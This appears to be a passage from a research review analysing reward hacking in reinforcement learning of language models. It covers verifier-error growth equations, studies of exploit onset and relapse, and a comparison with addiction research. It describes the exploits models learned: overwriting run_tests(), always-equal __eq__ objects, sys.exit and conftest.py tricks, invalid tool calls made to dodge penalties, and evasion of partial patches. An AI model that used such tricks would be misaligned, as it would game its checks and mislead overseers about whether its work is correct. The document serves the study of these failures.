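Training takes gradient steps rather than jumping to the optimum, so the hacked share on a single prompt can change. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* derives an exact condition for when it grows. It divides outputs into correct answers ($G$), exploits that the verifier accepts ($H$) and rejected answers ($N$). Let $p$ now be the total probability of acceptance and $q$ the hacked share, so that exploits have probability $pq$ and correct answers $p(1-q)$.

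For each group $S$, let $s_S = \nabla_\theta \log \Pr(S)$ be the direction in parameter space that increases the group's log-probability fastest. The log-odds of an exploit against a correct answer are $z = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$. When training follows the reward gradient $g$, they change at the rate

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = (s_H - s_G)\cdot g.$$

The reward gradient combines the directions for the two accepted groups in proportion to their probabilities: $g = p\,[(1-q)s_G + q\,s_H]$. Probabilities sum to 1, so raising acceptance also means lowering rejection, and $g = -(1-p)s_N$. Multiplying the first expression by $1-p$, the second by $p$, and adding them gives

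$$g = p(1-p)\,[\,s_G - s_N + q\,(s_H - s_G)\,].$$

Substituting this into the equation for $z$ splits the growth rate into two parts:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = p(1-p)\Big[\underbrace{(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N)}_{\text{correctness-to-hack leakage}} + \underbrace{q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2}_{\text{hack bias}}\Big].$$

The hacked share grows exactly when the bracket is positive. Hack bias is the simplest form of the feedback loop. As exploits make up more of the accepted outputs, more of the update reinforces exploits. Hack bias is never negative, and for fixed directions it grows with $q$. Leakage measures a side effect of learning to be correct. It is positive if the direction that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours exploits over correct answers, and negative if it favours correct answers over exploits. Negative leakage can outweigh hack bias and make the hacked share fall.

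The simplest softmax case has one prompt, one answer in each group, and a separate logit for each answer. In the order $G, H, N$, the difference $s_H - s_G$ is $(-1, 1, 0)$ and $s_G - s_N$ is $(1, 0, -1)$. The squared length of $s_H - s_G$ is 2, so hack bias is $2q$. The dot product of the two differences is $-1$, so leakage is $-1$. The bracket is therefore $2q - 1$, and the hacked share grows only if it is already above one half.

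This counts against a simple version of the sampling explanation. If the model solves a problem 20% of the time and exploits it 0.09% of the time, $q$ is about 0.45%, far below the threshold of one half. Under these equations, the exploit's probability rises slightly at first, to about 0.11% when the model solves half of its attempts, because both accepted answers gain as failures decline. After that, it falls as the honest solution replaces it. For the exploit to take over on solvable problems, something has to lower the threshold.

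### What lowers the threshold

Honest solutions may vary more than exploits do. Suppose there are ten equally common correct programs, each with its own logit, and only one exploit. Hack bias is then $1.1q$ and leakage is $-0.1$, so the hacked share grows once it passes 1 in 11, the point at which the exploit becomes more common than any single correct program. Rad and colleagues find the same winner-take-all pattern in GRPO, where the answer that starts out most probable eventually displaces others that earn the same reward. They compare the process to natural selection, in which types with above-average fitness spread.

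This could matter in practice because a rigged `run_tests()` can be the same few lines for every problem, while honest programs differ in method and style. But the calculation treats each program's logit as separate, so it leaves out the fact that the ten correct programs share most of the model's parameters, and reinforcing one tends to make the others more likely.

The rejected answers also affect the threshold. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* tests this in a small simulation with eight prompts, a group of 16 answers per prompt, and four parameters shared across all prompts. In the main setting, the squared length of $s_H - s_G$ started at 4 and leakage at $-1$, which put the initial threshold at a hacked share of one quarter. Acceptance started at two thirds. When the hacked share started at 10%, acceptance and correctness rose together. When it started at 30%, correctness rose and then fell,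 and at 50%, correctness fell throughout the run.

A further simulation kept the initial hacked share at 30% and changed only the rejected answers. When their features were closer to correct answers than to exploits, leakage was $+1$, and correctness fell after a brief rise. When their features were closer to exploits, leakage was $-3$, and acceptance and correctness both kept rising. The rejected answers matter because raising acceptance means moving the model away from them. On a hard programming problem, most rejected answers are honest attempts that contain a bug, and they probably resemble correct programs more than they resemble programs that overwrite the tests. Moving away from them could therefore favour exploits, though nobody has measured leakage in a large coding model.

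A growing hacked share does not always mean that correctness is falling. Suppose acceptance rises from 60% to 70%. If the hacked share rises from 30% to 35% in the same period, correctness goes up from 42% to 45.5%. If it rises to 45%, correctness drops to 38.5%. In general, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that training raises reward while lowering correctness over some stretch if and only if, at some moment,

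$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}.$$

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted outputs shift towards exploits, and the right side is the correctness gained as the verifier accepts more outputs.

Both results assume that the verifier stays fixed and accepts every correct answer, and that training follows the exact gradient without sampling noise. The growth condition applies only at the current point in training, because the directions $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ change as the model learns. A hacked share that is growing now may therefore stop growing later. An engineer also cannot check the condition from the verifier's rewards, which do not distinguish $G$ from $H$, so the paper proposes auditing correctness.

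### Exploits that work on every prompt

A language model uses the same parameters for all its prompts, so an exploit that succeeds on one problem can become more probable on others. *Wrong the Same Way* studies this effect in a transformer with 101,706 parameters, which is small enough that the probability of every possible answer can be computed. The task is single-digit multiplication, with 64 problems and 100 possible two-digit answers. For each problem, the verifier accepts the right answer and one particular wrong answer. The experiment varies how many problems share a wrong answer while keeping the total number of verifier errors fixed.

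When the verifier accepts a particular wrong answer on one problem, the model becomes more likely to give that answer on other problems too, and a rejection makes it less likely. In an idealised case where all problems are alike, the wrong answer gains on the correct one, to a first approximation, when the fraction of problems on which the verifier accepts it exceeds the model's current pass rate. A wrong answer that is accepted on every problem meets this condition until the pass rate reaches 100%. Correct answers mostly differ from one problem to the next, so rewarding one does little to make the others more likely.

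With sampled GRPO and groups of eight, the hacked share fell by 10 percentage points on average when each wrong answer worked on only one problem, and rose by 66 points when the same wrong answer worked on all of them. It began to rise rather than fall once about 27% of the problems shared a wrong answer. In a comparison that used exact gradients, the change in hacked share no longer depended on how many problems shared a wrong answer when each problem had its own copy of the network, so that dependence came from the shared parameters.

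But the result depends on the training settings. With exact gradients and the Adam optimiser, the universal wrong answer hardly gained on average at the learning rate chosen by the study's selection rule, but gained 60 points at three times that rate. The model learned its wrong answers from contaminated examples before reinforcement learning began, so the experiment doesn't show how a model discovers an exploit.

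Even so, this is the most plausible way the sampling explanation can account for exploits that displace honest solutions. Overwriting `run_tests()` works on every LeetCode problem. It can become common first on the hardest problems, where no honest solutions compete with it, and the shared parameters can then make it more common on problems the model was learning to solve. An exploit that depends on a missing test case in one problem would not spread this way.

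### A test in a language model

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* also tests how an exploit grows under ordinary GRPO, using Qwen2-0.5B. The model must use a table in the prompt to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, then give all twelve resulting digits. The verifier checks only the last two. Each prompt contains a hint with the correct last pair and an incorrect beginning, so the model can earn full reward by copying it. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on correct solutions (30%), copied hints (30%) and rejected answers (40%). GRPO then ran for 20 rounds with 16 answers per round and no KL penalty.

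| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Correctness | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Hacked share | 56.2% | 97.8% |

The final figures are averages over five random seeds, and each of the three measures moved in the same direction in every seed. A second starting mixture, with fewer rejected examples, gave the same pattern. Correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5% as acceptance rose from 80.5% to 98.8%.

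The experiment shows that exploits can nearly eliminate equally rewarded correct answers within 320 sampled outputs, even with the noisy gradients and finite steps of real training. It is a weaker test of the growth condition, because the hacked share was already above one half in both starting mixtures and should rise even under the simplest softmax rule. Copying the hint also works on every prompt, so parameter sharing raises the hacked share too. A better test would start from a hacked share of a few per cent and vary how many prompts the exploit works on.

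### Predicting onset by simulating the samples

If an exploit grows through repeated sampling and reinforcement, a simulation of just those two steps should predict when it takes over. Deng and colleagues built such a simulator, called SimHack. For each prompt, it stores only the probabilities that the model will solve the problem, use an exploit or do something else. At each step, it draws rollouts from these probabilities and adjusts the probabilities with a rule fitted to real training runs. It has no value estimate and no record of whether a reward was expected.

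After fitting the rule to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, Deng and colleagues used the simulator to predict onset for the 4-billion-parameter model under eight training set-ups not used in the fitting. The typical error in the median onset was 11.3%. Estimating the median from five real runs of the same set-up gave an error of 23.5%, because onset varies widely from run to run.

This supports the sampling explanation's account of when exploits become dominant. Most of the information about that timing comes from which outputs happen to appear early in a run and how strongly updates reinforce them. There is less evidence here about why exploits on one problem lead to exploits on another. The fitted rule allows results on each prompt to change behaviour on all the others, and it would work equally well whether that spread came from overlapping gradients or from the model learning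 what its evaluator fails to check.

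## The learned-knowledge explanation, and whether an exploit survives repair of the reward

The learned-knowledge explanation holds that training on a flawed reward teaches a model what its evaluator misses. If so, the model may keep that knowledge after developers fix the flaw. Wang and colleagues hold a strong version of this view, in which a model that practises shortcuts comes to treat the evaluator as an object separate from the task.

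Exploits can take over even in a model that cannot reason about a verifier, as they did in the tiny multiplication model. It is still unclear whether knowledge of the evaluator adds to the feedback loop of sampling and reinforcement in larger models. If it does, the knowledge should appear before exploits become common, removing it should make exploits rarer, and it should remain after a repair stops them. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) tests these three predictions in one programming environment. The paper calls this knowledge PRIME, after the initials of its title.

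### Measuring what a model knows about its evaluator

The main experiments use GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model, on about 3,200 competitive-programming problems. The reward is the fraction of tests a program passes in an incomplete suite, which is run with the Python testing tool pytest. A complete suite stands in for the true reward. A program counts as an exploit if it scores at least 0.8 on the incomplete suite and below 0.1 on the complete one.

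The incomplete suite has three loopholes. A program can return an object that equals everything by overriding `__eq__`, the method Python uses to compare values. It can call `sys.exit` to end the run early. It can also change how the tests run by supplying a `conftest.py`, a settings file that pytest loads automatically. The prompt contains only the problem statement.

Beigi and colleagues divide the knowledge into three components:

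- **Correctness self-assessment:** judging whether a program does the intended task.
- **Proxy recognition:** predicting whether a limited evaluator would accept it.
- **Exploit reasoning:** explaining how a wrong program could be accepted anyway.

Beigi and colleagues look for each component in the reasoning the model writes while solving a problem and in its answers to direct questions about a fixed set of programs. Two other language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, score this text from 0 to 5, and their scores matched human labels on 92% of audited examples. For a third measurement, the researchers average the model's internal activations on high-scoring examples of each component and subtract the average on low-scoring ones. They compute the resulting direction in activation space at step 200 and apply it unchanged to earlier checkpoints.

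The PRIME score is the fraction of exploit programs in a fixed set for which the model's answers score at least 4 on all three components.

The direct questions are leading, which limits what this score can show. They mention a "limited proxy evaluator" and ask whether a concrete mechanism could let the program pass despite failing the task, so a good programmer could answer well without knowing anything about the evaluator used in training. The scoring guide for self-assessment also rewards a clear, well-justified judgement even if it is wrong.

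### What appears before exploits become common

Each component passed a threshold of 0.25 well before exploits did. Beigi and colleagues count hacking as sustained from the first of two consecutive evaluations in which exploits made up at least 25% of rollouts.

| | Step, from activations | Step, from direct questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness self-assessment | 22 | 27 |
| Proxy recognition | 43 | 47 |
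| Exploit reasoning | 96 | 103 |

Sustained hacking began at step 164. The pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%, while the pass rate on the incomplete tests climbed to 86%. The share of rollouts containing exploits levelled off near 65%. About a third of the exploit reasoning that the direct questions brought out was missing from the written reasoning.

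The order fits the learned-knowledge explanation but is weaker evidence than it looks. In a sample trace from the study, the model already submits an always-equal object at step 40, more than 60 steps before exploit reasoning passed its threshold. At that stage, the model's reasoning treated the trick as a correct solution. Across the fixed exploit programs, 82% of its reasoning at step 40 argued that the program was correct and 11% identified it as wrong. By step 200, those figures were 14% and 74%. So the early rise in self-assessment was mostly a rise in confident, mistaken judgements, and the model could have been earning reward from exploits for some time before it could explain them.

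The sampling explanation also predicts a long period when exploits are rare, before they reach 25%. Anything that grows steadily during that period will pass its own threshold first.

Some models try to attack tests without being trained to. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on LeetCode problems with write access to `run_tests()`, though the prompt never told them to use that access. In a large fraction of rollouts, the models tried to rewrite the function from the first step, but these early attempts failed. Successful exploits became dominant only after the models began replacing the test logic with print statements that always pass, so training mainly changed how the attack worked.

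### Forecasting and removing exploits

The PRIME score passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. As a better test, Beigi and colleagues compared 200 checkpoints from before onset to see whether the score predicted later exploits among checkpoints with similar exploit rates. Among those with exploits in under 5% of rollouts, the average exploit rate 20 steps later was 5% for low scores, 18% for intermediate scores and 37% for high scores. Low-scoring checkpoints that already had exploits in 15–30% of rollouts reached only 25%.

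This is good evidence that the score contains information a coarse exploit count doesn't, which makes it a candidate for an alarm. The evidence doesn't establish that the knowledge drives the growth. The lowest group includes checkpoints with exploit rates from 0.1% to 4.9%, and under the growth equation for standardised advantages, a checkpoint at 0.1% takes ten times as long to reach 25% as one at 4.9%. If the score is higher where exploits are slightly more common, it could forecast well just by tracking differences in exploit rate within the group.

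Deleting the knowledge is a more direct test. When Beigi and colleagues removed the three directions from the trained model's activations, the exploit rate fell by 26 percentage points, more than when they removed random directions or directions linked to coding success. Accuracy on coding questions without an evaluator fell only from 61% to 59%, whereas removing the coding-success directions cut it to 44%. Adding the three directions increased exploits.

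The model therefore uses something along these directions when it writes exploits. Beigi and colleagues don't regard deleting them as a clean remedy, because it also reduced programs that pass the incomplete tests but only partly solve the problem, and it increased ordinary failures. The directions were also deleted only after training, so an experiment would still have to suppress them throughout a run, and check whether the exploit takes over later than it otherwise would, to show that the knowledge makes exploits grow.

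Comparisons between models suggest that the knowledge is not sufficient. Among Qwen2.5 models, the final PRIME score and exploit rate rose together, from 0.10 and 8% at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.62 and 48% at 7 billion and 0.78 and 65% at 14 billion. But Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest score, 0.82, with an exploit rate of only 48%. The small Qwen model's results don't show that takeover requires knowledge either, because Deng and colleagues fitted their simulator to takeovers in a model less than half its size.

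The score also tracked behaviour outside programming. Beigi and colleagues asked every checkpoint questions without code that test for broadly harmful attitudes. The PRIME score accounted for 77% of the variation in misaligned answers and rose about 45 steps before the misaligned answers did. These are correlations across checkpoints, and the models were changing in many ways at once.

### Changing the reward midway

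Beigi and colleagues started the switch experiments from a single checkpoint near step 180, where 40% of rollouts contained exploits and the PRIME score was 0.74. They continued training copies of this checkpoint, each under a different reward, without telling the model about the change.

Three of the copies each had two loopholes closed and a different one left open. Within 60 steps, exploits had shifted to the open loophole. In the copies where they were the only exploit that still earned reward, always-equal objects reached 61% of rollouts, `conftest.py` exploits reached 54%, and `sys.exit` exploits reached 49%. Each made up at least 85% of the exploits in its copy. The model's ability to explain the surviving exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of that exploit did.

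Other experiments also find that after a partial repair, models turn to exploits that the repair missed. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), penalising only the exploits that a detector could recognise led models to use the ones it could not recognise at a high rate. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) repeatedly patched loopholes in simulated rule systems, including ones for drug patents and credit cards, over 100 rounds of training. Many patches targeted the wording of an exploit, and later outputs often used the same mechanism while appearing to comply.

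The sampling explanation can also account for redirection. If a model already uses several exploits, those that still earn reward continue to be reinforced after the others stop earning it. A fourth loophole, unlike any the model had used, would be a better test. The model should find it sooner if it has learned about evaluators in general, but not if it has only learned a habit of writing `sys.exit`.

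The remaining copies tested complete repairs and a meaningless reward:

| Reward after step 180 | Exploits in rollouts | PRIME score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Original incomplete tests | about 65% | 0.78 |
| Incomplete tests, all three loopholes closed | – | 0.73 |
| Complete tests (true reward) | 3% | 0.71 |
| Random number between 0 and 1 | 4–7% | about 0.15 |

Training on the true reward cut exploits from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, while correct programs recovered to nearly half of rollouts. The PRIME score stayed close to 0.73 throughout. In another copy, Beigi and colleagues trained on the true reward for 80 steps and then restored the original flawed tests. Exploits rose from 3% back to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

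The stable score alone shows little, because the true reward penalises submitting an exploit but not recognising one in somebody else's program, so training did not select against that ability. The fast return is a more interesting result than the stable score.

### Could leftover probability explain the fast return?

After the repair, the model still wrote exploits in 3% of rollouts. A batch of 256 would contain about eight of them, whereas the untrained model in the LeetCode environment produced about one every four steps. Training on the true reward doesn't bring the exploit rate to zero for the same reason that exploits spread slowly at first. As exploits become rarer, fewer groups contain one to correct. At 3%, about 61% of 16-answer groups contain none.

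The growth equation from the sampling explanation gives an estimate of how much this head start is worth. With standardised advantages and very large groups, the time to go from an exploit rate $p_0$ to a rate $p_1$ is

$$t = \frac{1-2p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}} - \frac{1-2p_1}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}.$$

The table applies this to a target of 25%, and adds the same calculation for groups of 16.

| Starting exploit rate | Time to 25%, very large groups | Time to 25%, groups of 16 |
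|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 32 | 148 |
| 0.3% | 17 | 46 |
| 3% | 4.4 | 5.7 |

The exploit's initial rate in *Steering RL Training* was 0.09%. Starting from 3% instead makes takeover about 7 times faster with very large groups and 26 times faster with groups of 16. The observed speed-up was 7.5 times. With groups of 16, an initial rate of about 0.3% would produce the same speed-up even if the model retained no knowledge of the evaluator.

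This is only a plausibility check, because Beigi and colleagues do not give the exploit rate before training, and the equation leaves out honest solutions, which also earn full reward and would slow the exploit's return. Even so, leftover probability could plausibly account for the entire speed-up.

The model's first rise in exploits is a fairer comparison than the full 164 steps. During that rise, checkpoints with a high PRIME score and an exploit rate below 5% reached an average rate of 37% 20 steps later. The repaired model's rise from 3% to 25% in 22 steps was no faster. Most of the 164 steps came before exploits reached a few per cent, and the repaired model didn't have to repeat that period.

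The forecasting results suggest that knowledge may still matter, because the exploit rate barely moved in 20 steps at checkpoints where it started below 5% and the PRIME score was low. A clearer test would use a model with a similar exploit rate but much less knowledge. The copy trained on random rewards comes close. Its PRIME score fell to about 0.15, the level of an honest model, but 4–7% of its rollouts still looked like exploits. Beigi and colleagues don't report switching this copy back to the flawed tests. The leftover-probability explanation predicts that the exploit would then return within 22 steps, whereas the lasting-knowledge explanation predicts a slower return.

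Beigi and colleagues conclude from the random-reward copy that the knowledge decays only when the reward is inconsistent. But training on random rewards may instead have damaged the model more generally. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so random rewards produce advantages as large as real ones, and 70 steps of these updates could easily degrade a model's ability to explain code. Measuring this copy's coding accuracy would help distinguish selective forgetting from general damage.

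The study's stated limits are that it covers only programming with pytest rewards and a few known loopholes, and that it does not prove PRIME is the only mechanism behind the exploits.

### Extinction and relapse

Addiction researchers see a similar pattern with extinction, in which a reward is withheld until an animal stops responding for it. *The Plasticity of Extinction*, a review of treatments based on extinction, describes it as new, active learning that does not erase the original association. A rat might learn to press a lever for cocaine in one chamber, stop pressing in another where no cocaine arrives, and start again when returned to the first. *Renewal and reacquisition of substance-associated relapse* explains this return, called renewal, as competition between the original memory and an inhibitory one that depends on where the animal learned it.

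The repaired coding model resembles the rat in that the behaviour nearly disappears while something that supports it remains. The closest match is reacquisition, where the animal relearns the response after the reward becomes available again. In the switch experiments, likewise, the prompts stayed the same and exploits earned reward again. Other kinds of relapse are a looser match because they happen without the reward. To test for renewal in a language model, researchers could change the appearance of the prompts, keep scoring answers with the complete tests, and check whether exploits came back.

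Time also affects animals and language models differently. Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik (2026), in *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery*, define spontaneous recovery as the return of an eliminated response after time away from extinction. In *Detrimental Effects of a Retrieval-Extinction Procedure on Nicotine Seeking*, rats that had stopped seeking nicotine or cocaine sought it again after 34 days of abstinence. A language model's parameters don't change while it is stored, so waiting cannot bring an exploit back.

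Resurgence, in which an old response returns because a newer one is no longer well rewarded, might have a closer counterpart in fine-tuning. Exploits would reappear when problems become too hard to solve honestly, even though the exploits still earn no reward.

None of this supports the addiction explanation in particular. Much of the evidence that extinction leaves the old association intact comes from rodents working for food, and *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment* notes that renewal also occurs in people and pigeons, and after learning based on unpleasant events. So a behaviour can return after extinction even when learning can cancel every prediction error. The rapid fall under the true reward doesn't distinguish between the explanations either, because Redish's drug term disappears when the drug is removed.

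Attempts to weaken the original memory in animals have had mixed results. In *A novel UCS memory retrieval-extinction procedure to inhibit relapse to drug seeking*, reactivating rats' memory of cocaine or its cues an hour before each extinction session reduced later relapse. A similar procedure in the experiment with the 34-day gap made no difference to cocaine seeking and increased nicotine seeking.

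### Other repairs to a reward

Some models cannot recover even when the reward improves. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training on simulated human preferences, which came from a much larger reward model that also measured true reward. In each round they collected preferences on the latest model's outputs, trained a new reward model, and optimised the language model against it with PPO.

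Restarting each round from the model as it was before reinforcement learning was the most reliable choice. When training continued from the previous round's model, that model over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, with an average true reward no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of old and new parameters helped on average but did not rescue the worst runs. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the model's outputs. This suggests that sampling is the problem, since a better reward can only reinforce good answers that the model still produces.

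*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a more optimistic theoretical result. Its method corrects a proxy reward over several rounds, using preferences between pairs of behaviours. Under its assumptions, once the best policy for the corrected reward stops changing, that policy does at least as well as a chosen reference policy. But the proof covers only the best policy for each reward, so it doesn't account for any habits a real model carries over from earlier rounds.

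Repairs to the reward often work while they are in place. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a Qwen model had picked up exploits from fine-tuning examples before reinforcement learning began. Penalising detected exploits brought them below 20%, and true reward recovered and kept improving. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes two repairs to Composer, Cursor's coding agent, which trains on interactions with real users. The developers had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail and thereby avoid a negative reward. Counting those calls as failures fixed the problem. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and a change to the reward stabilised its editing rate.

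A model that rarely uses an exploit under a corrected reward has not necessarily unlearned it. The test is to restore the flaw, as Beigi and colleagues did, but Jackson and colleagues report no such trial. Work on a related problem gives some reason to doubt that low exploit rates reflect unlearning. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) removed deceptive behaviour from open-weight models and found that ordinary fine-tuning on a few dozen examples could restore it.

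A rewarded habit can also outlast a repair by getting into the training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' growing use of goblins and gremlins in metaphors to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, that reward scored answers with these words higher than other answers to the same problem. The habit spread to conversations without the Nerdy setting, and the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI had to add an instruction against them to its coding agent's prompt.

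## Whether the learner can cancel the exploit's reward

The addiction and sampling explanations differ on whether an exploit keeps producing a positive prediction error after its reward has become routine. Animal experiments test whether Redish's mechanism works for drugs, and the PPO and GRPO formulas show whether fine-tuning has a similar mechanism.

### Blocking experiments with drugs

In blocking, an animal learns little about a cue added to one that already predicts the reward. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) explains that changing the reward's size or sensory qualities restores learning about the added cue.

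An artificial burst of dopamine activity can also restore learning that an established cue would otherwise block. *Dopamine Prediction Errors in Reward Learning and Addiction* (Keiflin and Janak, 2015) reviews an experiment in which rats learned that a sound predicted sucrose, and the experimenters then added a light. When the experimenters stimulated the rats' dopamine neurons during the sucrose, the rats later went to the place where sucrose arrived in response to the light alone. Rats that received the stimulation between trials responded little to the light. A well-timed dopamine signal can therefore act as a prediction error even when the animal fully expects the reward. If every dose of a drug produces such a signal, cues that already predict the drug should not block learning about new ones.

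Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007) tested the prediction in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus* and found that cocaine did show blocking. Redish describes a second failed prediction, in an experiment by Marks and colleagues. Rats learned to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, and the experimenters then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. Under Redish's rule, the remaining lever should have kept gaining value, since even a small dose adds some, but the results did not fit this.

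Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor* that cocaine is the wrong drug for the test. Cocaine raises dopamine by slowing its removal and inhibits the firing of dopamine neurons, whereas nicotine increases the brief bursts thought to carry the error. They trained 134 rats with either food or nicotine. In the blocking groups, one cue predicted the reward for ten days, and a second cue joined it for four more. In the comparison groups, the first cue never predicted the reward, so it should not have blocked learning about the second.

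Jaffe and colleagues then let the rats press a lever that switched on the second cue. A rat with no interest in the cue would make about half its presses on that lever. With food, the comparison group made 0.69 of its presses there and the blocking group made 0.59, which is the normal blocking effect. With nicotine, the shares were 0.55 and 0.57.

Neither nicotine figure differed reliably from one half, so this is weak evidence that blocking was absent. The rats had barely learned about the second cue even when it was unblocked, so there was little learning to block. Jaffe and colleagues base a stronger claim against blocking on the seven nicotine rats that had responded most to the first cue. Their share fell from 0.91 for the first cue to 0.74 for the second, which was not a significant drop, but with seven animals a drop of that size could easily miss significance. The analysis also compared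 the two cues within these rats, instead of comparing the rats with others whose second cue was unblocked.

Redish summarises the study as finding normal blocking in most nicotine rats and none in the high responders. The original result was less clear-cut, because the nicotine group as a whole showed no blocking either. An effect in some animals is still possible, but the study isn't strong evidence for one.

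### What happens to dopamine as a drug becomes familiar

The evidence for the chemical half of Redish's account is stronger. Keiflin and Janak report that cocaine's effect on dopamine persists after an animal has learned to expect the drug, and is the same whether the animal or the experimenter gives the dose. Researchers have also observed the predicted double signal, at the cue and again at the drug, though Redish notes that the two appeared in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, a brain region that receives dopamine. It is still unclear whether the persistent signal makes the value of the drug's cue grow without limit.

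Lehmann, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids*, recorded the same dopamine neurons while rats heard one tone that predicted sucrose and another that predicted remifentanil, a short-acting opioid. Redish's model implies a larger response to the opioid cue. Across 21 neurons, the responses to the two cues did not differ significantly, although the rats would work harder for the opioid than for sucrose.

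A second experiment compared water with water plus remifentanil. The neurons responded slightly more to the cue for the combined reward, but the difference was just as large in rats that had received only salt water instead of the drug, so the drug can't explain it. In both experiments, opioid exposure was associated with stronger responses to nearly everything, including cues for natural rewards and the rewards themselves. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that opioids make dopamine neurons more excitable, which amplifies learning about whatever happens in the setting where the animal takes the drug.

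Lehmann and colleagues didn't swap the cues between rats, so differences between the sounds could have hidden an effect. Firing in the cell body also may not match dopamine release elsewhere. The rats' behaviour showed a stronger reaction to the drug cue, so some other process must have directed them towards the drug.

The most direct test of runaway value is *Conditioned accumbal dopamine transients forecast individual preference for drug versus natural rewards* (Pascoli, Python and colleagues, 2026). Mice pressed levers for a drop of fat solution or for a brief light pulse that directly activated their dopamine neurons. As the mice learned, a dopamine signal appeared at the cue for each reward. The signal at delivery vanished for fat but persisted for the light pulse, as Redish's model requires.

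In the next stage, 29 of the mice had at least 500 more trials over four weeks. With the drug term from the earlier worked example, 500 more rewards would add 1.25 to a value that started near 1. But the mice's dopamine responses to the stimulation cue and the fat cue did not change, and the nine mice that had shown no preference beforehand shifted slightly towards the fat. Evidently, a persistent signal at delivery does not have to keep raising the cue's value. The rising baseline that Dezfouli and colleagues proposed would produce this result.

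Increasing the stimulation from 2 bursts to 30 raised the cue response, and many mice switched their preference to the stimulation, which is ordinary learning about a larger reward. When Pascoli and colleagues withheld an expected stimulation, dopamine dipped, so the mice had also learned to predict it.

### Defences of the drug-error account

Redish responds to the negative results by arguing that most animals that take drugs do not become addicted, so tests on whole groups could miss runaway value in the few that do. For instance, most rats choose saccharin over cocaine when offered both, even though they will press a lever more times for cocaine. A minority choose cocaine, and these rats will also cross an electrified floor to reach it. Nobody had tested whether blocking fails in these rats.

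The reply partly answers the extended-training result. In Pascoli and colleagues' first group of 68 mice, 19% preferred the brief stimulation to fat. The 29 mice in the long experiment formed only two groups, one that preferred fat and one with no clear preference, so the test included few of the animals in which Redish would expect runaway value. But the reply makes the theory harder to refute, unless researchers identify the vulnerable animals before testing them.

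A different fault may matter more in those animals. When a foot shock sometimes accompanied a longer stimulation, 18 of 27 mice switched to fat. In the other nine, the dopamine response to the stimulation cue stayed high, which Pascoli and colleagues interpret as a failure to update the cue's value. *Featured Paper of the Month* (2019), from the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, describes something similar in rats that had taken cocaine. Their dopamine neurons failed to reduce their firing when an expected reward did not arrive. However, Lehmann and colleagues found that after opioids, dopamine still dipped normally when expected sucrose did not arrive.

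Keiflin and Janak point out that Redish's model treats every dose alike, whereas repeated use changes the brain in ways that could make value grow faster than the model predicts. Other objections concern dopamine itself. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* (Manu, 2025) cites evidence that mice without dopamine still develop a preference for cocaine.

Redish later broadened his account. In *Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process*, Redish, Jensen and Johnson (2008) treat addiction as misperformance in a decision system that includes both deliberation and habit. In reply to critics, they added vulnerabilities from Pavlovian learning, in which a learned cue triggers an action directly. The excess dopamine error became one vulnerability among several. A person might also form drug habits unusually fast, hold false beliefs about what a drug will do, or care little about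 the future. Redish calls addiction a symptom with many possible causes and argues that treatment should depend on which causes are present.

An analogy with "addiction" therefore doesn't by itself imply a non-compensable error in the training algorithm.

### Expected reward under PPO and GRPO

In the LeetCode example, an exploit earns 3.5 points and a failed program earns 0.5. On a problem that the model never solves honestly, an exploit rate of $p$ gives an expected reward of $0.5 + 3p$. If PPO's value model has learned this correctly, each exploit produces a surprise of

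$$3.5 - (0.5 + 3p) = 3(1-p).$$

| Exploit rate | Expected reward | Surprise from each exploit | GRPO groups of 16 with only exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.80 | 2.70 | almost none |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.50 | almost none |
| 90% | 3.20 | 0.30 | 19% |
| 99% | 3.47 | 0.03 | 85% |
| 99.9% | 3.497 | 0.003 | 98% |

The surprise shrinks because the reward has a ceiling. PPO normally trains the value model to minimise its squared error, which corrects both overestimates and underestimates. If the estimate overshoots to 4, the next exploit produces an error of −0.5, which lowers the estimate. The maximum in Redish's model prevents this downward correction.

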